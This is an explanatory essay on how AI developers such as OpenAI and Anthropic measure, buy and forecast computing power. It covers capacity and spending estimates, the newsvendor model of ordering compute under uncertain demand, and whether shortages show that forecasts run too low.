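# Growth in AI developers' demand for computing power, and whether forecasts of it run too low

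## Computing power, how AI developers buy it, and what counts as an underestimate

Companies that build large AI models need so much computing power, or compute, that it takes years to arrange. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent most of theirs, and they sign the contracts well before they know how many customers they will have. They risk limits and outages for paying users if they order too little, and bills for unused machines if they order too much. AI developers, their suppliers and outside forecasters may keep expecting too little demand, but the common reports of shortages don't establish this, because a shortage can have several causes and only some of them involve a bad forecast.

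### Chips, training and inference

AI chips are processors that carry out the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most come from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model. The chips process huge quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and each token requires another round of arithmetic. A model that spends an hour on a programming task therefore uses far more compute than one that answers a short question.

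Company figures for training usually also include research, including the many trial runs that never become a product. The research group Epoch AI found, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research compute for work other than the final training run. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

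The split between research and inference depends on customer demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a developer first decides how much compute to buy in total, and customer demand then determines how much of it goes to inference. Research gets the rest, so it has less compute when demand is higher than the developer expected and more when demand is lower.

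### Measuring compute

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into equivalents of a reference chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

Companies themselves more often talk in gigawatts (GW), the electric power that their data centres can draw. To get from gigawatts to H100e one has to know which chips are drawing the power. OpenAI, for example, put its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW, nearly all of it Nvidia chips. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allow a rough conversion:

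- An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,453 watts.
- A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s.
- OpenAI probably had about 1.48 chips of the older generation for each newer one. That bundle draws 4,240 watts and amounts to 4.01 H100e, or roughly 945 H100e per megawatt.
- 1,900 megawatts times 945 gives 1.8 million H100e.

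Epoch AI's full model also accounts for older chips still in service and uncertainty about the 1.9 GW figure. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The total depends heavily on the chip mix, since 1.9 GW would correspond to 1.3 million H100e with only H100s and 2.3 million with only GB200s. A developer can therefore gain compute without using more power by replacing old chips with new ones. The total also depends on whether a company means the power that reaches the computing equipment or the power that enters the building, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as much because of cooling and other losses.

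The third measure is dollars, expressed as either an up-front cost or a yearly cost. A typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amodei, talking to Patel, gave a yearly cost of roughly $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. The two are compatible because $38 billion spread over five years, plus running costs, is about $8.5 billion a year before interest and the owner's profit. Rental prices can also be used to convert spending into a number of chips. At the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year, and Epoch AI assumed that it paid $1.95 per H100e per hour. At that price, the spending would rent 209,000 H100e for all 8,760 hours of a year.

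None of the three units measures useful work perfectly. A forecast can be right about spending but wrong about quantity because rental prices changed. H100e reflects peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and software. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecast should therefore be judged only against outcomes in the same unit.

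### How developers get compute

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and, since May 2026, from SpaceX. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' computing power, for which they compete with other uses. Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind had between a third and two thirds of the AI chips Google was running at the end of 2025, while the rest served advertising, search and outside customers, including Anthropic.

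The rental contracts are long and hard to leave. Anthropic had to disclose its own when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion and run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, and most of the total is for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though the newsletter writer Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. A late data centre would therefore leave Anthropic short of compute but not paying for the missing machines, while a shortage of customers would leave it paying for capacity it didn't need. Many of those customers can cut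 their usage or quit with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

A few deals are easier to end. Under a contract SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A developer that ordered too little computing power can use deals like this to get more, if someone has spare chips.

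Anthropic has also begun to lease chips and buildings more directly, in a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how an earlier set of leases works. A company created solely for the purpose borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the loans. Separate companies borrow to build the data centres and lease them to an operator, Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, and the rent on each building starts when it is ready. Investors provided about $15.2 billion for five such sites before construction began, relying on rent that was not yet due.

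Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and the leased TPUs fit that timeline. Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025. The racks arrive in about sixteen stages, and by summer 2027, some twenty months after the announcement, lenders expect to have paid out around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion they committed. Very large sites can take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI counted two years from the start of construction for a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, and four to five for Hyperion, a still larger Meta project. A major upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years, so a supplier that waits for firm orders before starting one will deliver late.

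### Wanted, planned, bought, delivered, used

There are five different quantities between the computing power a customer wants and the chips in use, and news reports tend to switch from one to another. Suppose a developer orders compute in January 2025 for use in January 2027, with the following results.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented figure (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | What customers would use at current prices if nothing held them back, plus the research the developer meant to do | 400 |
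| Planned | What the developer expected to need when it placed the order | 300 |
| Bought | What its contracts cover for that date | 280 |
| Delivered | Chips installed, powered and running | 240 |
| Used | Chips actually at work | 230 |

The developer is 160,000 H100e short of what people want. The low forecast accounts for 100,000 of that gap. Another 20,000 comes from the decision to buy less than planned, which a developer may make out of caution. The remaining 40,000 comes from late delivery, which would have happened even with a perfect forecast.

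Late delivery is a large factor in practice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* made the same distinction between capacity under contract and capacity with power, permits and a connection. Chips also wait weeks or months for installation after leaving the factory, and a large share of the chips in a fast-growing fleet are new. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had about 3.4 million running.

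The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead. Nobody can use a chip that has not arrived, so use can never exceed delivered capacity. In the example, use would be 230,000 H100e whether people wanted 400,000 or four million. Statisticians call such data censored, which here means that use shows only the minimum that demand could have been. Dividing use by the planned 300,000 gives 0.77, which would suggest that the developer overestimated demand. But if people wanted 400,000, the ratio of demand to plan is 1.33, and the developer underestimated it.

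The missing demand shows up indirectly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026, and The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable as server capacity fell behind. These reports are decent evidence of a shortage, but it is hard to judge its size from them because people who gave up or never signed up do not appear in usage logs.

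Busy chips do not prove a shortage, because research takes up whatever capacity customers leave. A developer that bought far too much for its customers could still keep every chip running. Since researchers can nearly always find a use for more, the first row of the table counts only the research that the developer meant to do. Epoch AI's figures for compute "used" by a developer belong in the row for delivered capacity, because they are estimates, based mostly on power and spending, of what the developer has available.

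### The forecast ratio

Dividing each outcome by its forecast makes it possible to compare forecasts of different things. This forecast ratio is above 1 when the forecast was too low and below 1 when it was too high. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on long-lived assets in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), for a ratio of 1.01. The forecast was very accurate, but Epoch AI made it when the quarter was already under way, and it covered companies' spending rather than customers' demand.

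It is better to average the logarithms of these ratios than the ratios themselves. If one forecaster expects half of what happens and another expects double, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, as if forecasts tended to be too low, even though the two forecasters are off by the same factor in opposite directions. The natural logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to zero.

Logarithms also suit errors about growth, because these errors compound. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute today and plans for demand to grow 3x a year, but it grows 4x a year. After one year, the developer has planned for 300 units and needs 400, a ratio of 1.33. After two years, the figures are 900 and 1,600, and the ratio is 1.78. After three years it is 2.37, and after *n* years it is (4/3)^*n*. The logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.29 each year because the error in yearly growth stays the same.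 Dividing the logarithm by the number of years ahead therefore makes a one-year forecast comparable with a three-year forecast.

The same arithmetic applies to overestimates. If a developer plans for demand to grow 4x a year and it grows 3x, the ratio of actual to planned demand is 0.75 after one year and 0.56 after two. With two-year lead times, the developer will be paying for nearly twice the computing power it needs. It can reduce either kind of error by revising its orders, but only for computing power it has not yet contracted to buy.

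### What "routinely" would require

Showing that people routinely underestimate demand for compute requires more than one large miss. It requires several forecasts, each recorded with a number and a date before the outcome was known. An executive's later remark that growth surprised everyone does not qualify, because it gives no forecast figure to compare with the outcome. The outcome must also be known, and it must be the same quantity as the forecast, in the same unit. Forecasts of demand during a shortage often fail this condition because supply limits what buyers can purchase, so one can calculate only a lower limit on the ratio of actual to forecast demand.

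How the forecasts were chosen probably matters more than any of this. Accurate forecasts rarely make news the way large misses do, so a sample drawn from memory or headlines will overrepresent whichever kind of error, too low or too high, has recently made news. A fair sample contains every forecast that meets a rule set in advance, including those that were too high.

For forecasts to count as running too low, their errors must also tend in that direction. If a forecaster means a number as the middle of the range, the outcome should exceed it about half the time, so even good forecasters will sometimes be too low. Eight low forecasts out of ten would be suggestive, since chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in eighteen. But that calculation assumes the ten errors are independent. Ten analysts who all failed to foresee the same jump in demand in the same year have made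 something closer to one error. A sample therefore needs to cover several years and several kinds of forecaster before a pattern in its errors is much help in judging a developer's next order.

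## How fast developers' computing capacity and spending have grown

OpenAI's electric power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power about quadrupled each year. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity in gigawatts over several years. For the others, analysts estimate capacity from spending reports, known data centres and guesses about how a parent company divides its chips.

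### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI gave its year-end capacity as 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. These figures are rounded, and 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so capacity could have grown anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold in 2024. Over the two years together, the range narrows to an average of between 2.7-fold and 3.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the equivalent computing power at about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI calculates each year's additions separately, whereas the rough conversion in the previous section used a single chip mix for the whole fleet. OpenAI rents on long contracts, so the chips it added in 2024 were still running in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new chips had the same mix as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier.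 It divides the new megawatts among the chip types in proportion to the power each type's sales would draw, then divides each type's share by its watts per chip to get the number of chips.

Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, which draw 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, which draw 1,000. The H100s would get 60 megawatts and the A100s 40, enough for 40,000 of each. An A100 has about 0.32 times the peak speed of an H100, so the 100 megawatts would come to about 53,000 H100e.

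OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electric power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's figures for whole servers imply about 340 H100e per megawatt for A100s, 690 for H100s and 1,210 for GB200s. OpenAI's fleet averaged 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023, 643 a year later and 917 at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its electric power rose 9.5-fold and its computing power per megawatt rose 1.8-fold, so its total computing power rose 17-fold.

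Epoch AI checked its power-based estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity by dividing the company's reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, by rental prices. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, giving 1.64 million H100 equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. They differ more for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Capacity therefore grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 according to the power figures, but only 3.2-fold according to the spending figures. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI published them directly, while the spending method requires guessing how quickly the bill rose within each year.

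### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute are below, in thousands of H100e. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is SpaceX's AI developer, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is the Meta division that works on leading AI models.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 4.5x |
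| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | 3.0x |

The growth rates are less certain than they look because the 2024 estimates are even rougher than those for 2025. DeepMind's 90% interval for 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval for 2025 because most of its chips are in two large data centres near Memphis that SpaceX has described in some detail.

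The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta reports how many chips its AI laboratory gets. Google has said that its cloud business used about half of its AI compute in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outsiders and much of the computing used to run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Google probably had 3.4 million H100e running, so DeepMind's share would be about 1.6 million. Both guesses have wide ranges, from 20% to 61% for the cloud half and from 40% to 81% for the other half.

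Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running. It uses many of those chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 33% to 81%, based partly on offhand remarks by industry analysts on a podcast. Meta also began renting chips from cloud companies late in the year, which could have added nothing or nearly 280,000 H100e.

The estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity starts from 1.4 GW of power, a figure OpenAI gave its investors in a memo about Anthropic. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing power per megawatt than the rest of the fleet, so the average comes to 865 H100e per megawatt. The 1.4 GW figure is plausible, even though OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, because one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e by itself.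 The estimate of 5.7-fold growth from 2024 to 2025 is less reliable, because Epoch AI derived the 2024 figure from spending and the 2025 figure from power.

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI also depends on what counts as a developer's compute. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers, and Epoch AI includes these chips in Anthropic's total. Epoch AI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft paid for and used to sell OpenAI's models. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter.

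### Spending

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates from such figures that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x.

A growth rate of this kind is the constant yearly multiple that best fits the data. For Anthropic, the end points alone give nearly the same rate. Its third-quarter spending is almost $40 billion when annualized, about 90 times the 2023 level. The middle of that quarter is about 3.1 years after the middle of 2023, so spending grew by an average of a little over 4x a year.

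Actual spending grew much less evenly. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If those figures cover roughly the same costs as the others, Anthropic's spending grew 5.8-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, then nearly fivefold a year up to the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the previous year's.

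Rental prices per unit of computing power fell in 2024 and 2025, so a developer's capacity could grow faster than its spending. Prices rose in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and that Anthropic may have paid SpaceX well above the usual rate. At its full price of $1.25 billion a month, the SpaceX contract alone would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Higher prices therefore probably explain some of Anthropic's recent spending growth, and its capacity may have grown more slowly than its spending.

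Anthropic's revenue grew faster than either computing capacity or spending. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). A developer can earn more per dollar of compute by raising prices, running its models more efficiently or moving chips from research to paying customers.

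### Research and inference

The last of these is hard to track from outside because few developers publish the split. Anthropic's 2025 figures imply that 60% of its compute spending went to research and training and 40% to inference. Epoch AI estimated the inference cost from Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which leave 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers.

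OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, with roughly 900,000 H100e for that purpose at the end of the year, and the other half for inference. A larger share had gone to research in 2024, so its inference capacity must have grown faster in 2025 than its total capacity.

The two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and training, or 79% of its compute spending, and $38 million on inference. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on research and training, or 95%, and $9 million on inference. Over those periods, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and Z.ai $27 million, far less than Anthropic. A company with few customers still has to pay for research if it wants to compete, and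 inference takes a larger share of compute spending as sales grow.

Total compute is therefore a poor measure of customer demand. At least half of the compute at each of these companies went to work that managers chose to do and could have cut back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how developers allocate their compute, which would remove much of the guesswork.

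### The world's chips

Developers' computing growth looks less unusual when compared with the world's total computing capacity from AI chips, which has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the estimate comes from fitting a trend to the computing power sold each quarter. Sales only measure additions to capacity, but if they grow at a constant rate for long enough, total capacity ends up growing at the same rate.

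The growth rate has not been constant. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100-generation chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter by all manufacturers was then growing roughly 6x a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that these quarterly additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom, however, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

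The stock of computing capacity can keep growing faster than annual additions to it for a while. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold, to 53 million. If additions grew 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock would grow about 2.6-fold.

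OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose. Epoch AI cautions that a few year-end figures are not enough to establish a stable trend in either.

### Rapid growth and what people expected

OpenAI's computing capacity tripled in 2024. Predicting the same growth for 2025 would have given 1.8 GW at the end of that year. OpenAI reported an estimated 1.9 GW, a forecast ratio of 1.06. Since such a simple forecast would have been almost right, fast growth alone is not evidence that anyone expected less.

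Anthropic's spending was much harder to predict with the same method. Extending the 5.8-fold growth of 2024 would have given about $14 billion for 2025, more than twice the actual $6.8 billion. Extending the 2.7-fold growth of 2025 would have given $18.5 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic spent about that much in the first nine months. These estimates were made in hindsight and nobody published them as forecasts, but they suggest that a planner who relied on the previous year's growth could easily have ordered far too much computing power for 2025 and far too little for 2026.

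Comparing developers' computing capacity does not establish how much growth in demand they expected. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, took OpenAI's lead as a sign that Anthropic had underestimated the growth in demand for compute. That may be true, but Anthropic could also have less capacity because it expected the growth and chose not to risk buying enough to meet it. Amodei had told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors, and he presented this as the responsible choice.

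## Why a developer may knowingly buy too little

Amodei's case for restraint starts from the fact that a developer must order compute before it knows what the compute will earn. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown about tenfold in each of the past three years and would end 2025 between $8 billion and $10 billion. He did not know whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion a year later. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that he calls this range the "cone of uncertainty", and that Anthropic tries to buy an amount of compute it could pay for even in a 10th-percentile outcome, where only one outcome in ten would be worse.

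### The bankruptcy argument

Amodei gave Patel the arithmetic two months later. If a revenue run rate of $10 billion at the start of 2026 kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of that year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A developer that ordered compute to match would owe $1 trillion a year for five years. When the bills began, its revenue would be only $100 billion if the growth came a year late, or $250 billion if revenue grew fivefold a year instead. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would cover either gap for about two months.

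Amodei also said that revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the buyer. That is true only if the developer spends its entire expected revenue on compute. In another example from the same interview, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a developer expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy $667 billion of compute. Revenue of $800 billion would cover that cost, but $250 billion would still bankrupt the developer. The argument is therefore strong for forecasts that are off by a year or more and much weaker for forecasts that are off by 20%.

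It also treats the order as a single, irreversible purchase. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion by early November 2026, of which about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier finding financing. But only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion was due in the first twelve months, so Anthropic could do little about its near-term bills.

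Patel asked why someone who expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within one to three years would not buy far more computing power. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, which might take a year or two, or conceivably five. A developer that buys too much before the revenue arrives could therefore go bankrupt, even if it is right about what its models will do.

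### The newsvendor rule

Operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions, has a standard model for this problem, in which a newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Any papers left unsold by evening are worthless. Compute is similar because an unused hour of a chip's time can't be saved for later.

Let each unit of compute cost *c* and earn *p* if a customer uses it. The developer orders *q* units, and *F(q)* is the probability that demand turns out to be *q* or less. The last unit ordered earns *p* only if demand exceeds *q*, which has probability 1 − *F(q)*. Its expected profit is

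*p*(1 − *F(q)*) − *c*.

The developer should keep adding units until this falls to zero, which happens when

*F(q)* = (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

The right-hand side is the developer's profit margin on each unit it sells. The probability of a shortage is one minus that margin, or *c*/*p*. A developer with a 40% margin should therefore expect to run short 60% of the time, even if it knows the exact probability of every level of demand.

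How much a developer orders depends on how likely it thinks different levels of demand are. Demand that grows by uncertain multiples is skewed, with a longer tail above the median than below it. A common way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve. If the median is 100 units, with a one-in-ten chance of demand below 50 and a one-in-ten chance of demand above 200, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.54. The mean is 116, because the very high outcomes pull it up.

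Anthropic's margins provide two realistic cases. Its reported gross margin for 2025 was 40%. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, it spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and had revenue of $16.28 billion, for a margin of about 85%. Under the rule, a developer with a 40% margin orders at the 40th percentile of demand, or 87 units, and a developer with an 85% margin orders 175 units.

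The order doubles even though the demand forecast is the same. This matters because margins can change between ordering compute and receiving it. According to Parekh, Anthropic's compute spending, including research, fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A planner who forecast 2026 demand correctly but expected 2025 margins to last would have ordered about half as much compute as the later margins justified.

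### Spare capacity and a limit on losses

Unused compute is usually worth something. If the developer can recover *s* for each spare unit, the rule becomes

*F(q)* = (*p* − *c*)/(*p* − *s*).

If the developer can recover half the cost of spare chips, its order rises from 87 to 110 units at the 40% margin and from 175 to 213 at the 85% margin. It might rent those chips to someone else, but it would probably get a poor price, since weak demand for its models may well mean weak demand for everyone's.

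Spare chips can also be used for research, and Amodei and Patel disagreed mainly about how much that is worth. Amodei argued that research has diminishing returns. Raising its share of compute from 50% to 70% gives researchers only 1.4 times as much, and he thought the extra $20 billion in his example might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel thought that more research could be worth a great deal if AI progress was fast. In the formula, the order grows without limit as *s* approaches *c*, so someone who believes that additional research is worth what the chips cost would keep buying until they ran out of money.

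But research does not bring in money in time to cover this year's bills, and a developer that runs out of cash cannot wait for the results. Amodei's 10th-percentile rule guards against this. Suppose each unit costs $15 and earns $100, the 85% margin, and the developer has also promised to spend $3,300 on research compute, about a third of its median revenue. In a 10th-percentile year it sells 50 units for $5,000. After paying for research it has $1,700 left, enough for 113 units. Limiting the order to that amount reduces it from 175 units to 113 and raises the chance of a shortage from 15% to 41%.

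| Situation | Order (median demand is 100) | Chance that demand exceeds the order |
|---|---|---|
| 40% margin | 87 | 60% |
| 40% margin, half the cost of spare units recovered | 110 | 43% |
| 85% margin | 175 | 15% |
| 85% margin, half the cost of spare units recovered | 213 | 8% |
| 85% margin, able to pay all bills in a 10th-percentile year | 113 | 41% |

The example also reconciles two of Amodei's remarks that seem to conflict. In *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors*, he says of the range from $20 billion to $50 billion, "I plan for the lower side of it". In February he told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to capture "pretty strong upside worlds", though not another tenfold year. A company with good margins can do both, because it can afford many more chips than it would need in a bad year. That is what he meant by calling margins the buffer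 between buying too much and buying too little. If Anthropic bought only what it would need in a 10th-percentile year, it would run short nine times out of ten, which is optimal under the newsvendor rule only at a 10% margin.

Cash reserves and customers who commit in advance both loosen the limit. Anthropic has offered businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel. Kahn put Anthropic's contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, far less than the roughly $70 billion of compute and lease payments due in the year starting in October.

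### When a developer can buy more later

The basic rule assumes that a developer loses the sale if it runs short of compute. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar said the developer could instead limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic bought extra compute on a large scale in the third quarter of 2026, when short-term capacity accounted for $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill. The company said this capacity cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's total compute spending was 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter.

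Suppose short-term compute costs *e* per unit and long-term compute costs *c*. Adding one unit to the long-term order costs *c* for certain and saves *e* whenever demand exceeds the order. The best order *q* therefore satisfies *F(q)* = (*e* − *c*)/*e*, where *F(q)* is the probability that demand does not exceed *q*. This holds whatever the margin, as long as serving the customer is still profitable at the short-term price. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, *F(q)* is one third, so the developer should order 79 units on long contracts and expect to need more two times out of three.

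This assumes that chips are always available to rent, which is doubtful when every developer is short at once. Still, it shows that buying expensive compute in a hurry can be part of a sensible plan. Anthropic applies similar logic in its leasing programme. It secures data centre space early but waits to commit to chips until its needs are "more certain", so its early chip orders will understate what it expects to use.

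### What shortages and profits reveal about forecasts

A forecast is biased if outcomes fall on one side of its median more often than chance would explain. A developer is being cautious if it deliberately orders less than the median forecast. Forecasts that are biased low and cautious orders both lead to shortages, so an observer needs to see the forecast, preferably with its range, as well as the order to tell them apart.

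A developer with a 40% margin that follows the newsvendor rule would have about a one-in-six chance of running short in at least eight years out of ten. The chance of demand exceeding an unbiased median forecast that often is about one in eighteen. Counting shortages as forecasting errors therefore makes good forecasters look biased.

Planning figures cause the same confusion. Amodei did not say that $20 billion and $50 billion were the 10th and 90th percentiles of his expectations for 2026, but if they were, and the distribution was lognormal, the median would be about $32 billion. Even if the outcome matched that median exactly, anyone who treated a $20 billion plan as his forecast would find that the outcome was 1.6 times the forecast.

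Profit is also a poor guide to whether a developer is buying too little compute. Amodei told Patel that developers profit when they have underestimated demand and lose money when they have overestimated it. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion for compute and plans to use half of it for inference, which would earn $150 billion. If customers want only half as much inference as planned, revenue is $75 billion and the developer loses $25 billion. If they want 50% more than planned, revenue is $225 billion and the developer makes $125 billion, but its researchers get only half the compute planned for them. Patel asked whether Anthropic's forecast of profits in 2028 meant that it was systematically underinvesting. Amodei said no. In his example, a developer that forecasts demand exactly still makes $50 billion, which supports his answer.

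### Explanations that do involve bias

People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they extend it by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed participants an invented pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

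The index grew 2.7-fold a year, close to the growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity. A participant whose answer was a tenth of the correct value implicitly expected growth of only 1.7-fold a year. Over a two-year lead time, the same error in the growth rate would make a forecast too low by a factor of 2.5.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound growth, and estimated that about a third of them still ignored compounding entirely. If a quantity triples each year, someone who made this mistake would expect 100 units to become 500 after two years instead of 900.

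AI developers are unlikely to make this particular mistake, because their planners use spreadsheets, which compound correctly. Amodei correctly calculated what $10 billion would become if it grew tenfold twice, but he doubted that this would happen. The experiments are more relevant to people who judge growth from a chart or a headline, and have little bearing on someone who has calculated where a trend leads and then decided how far to trust it.

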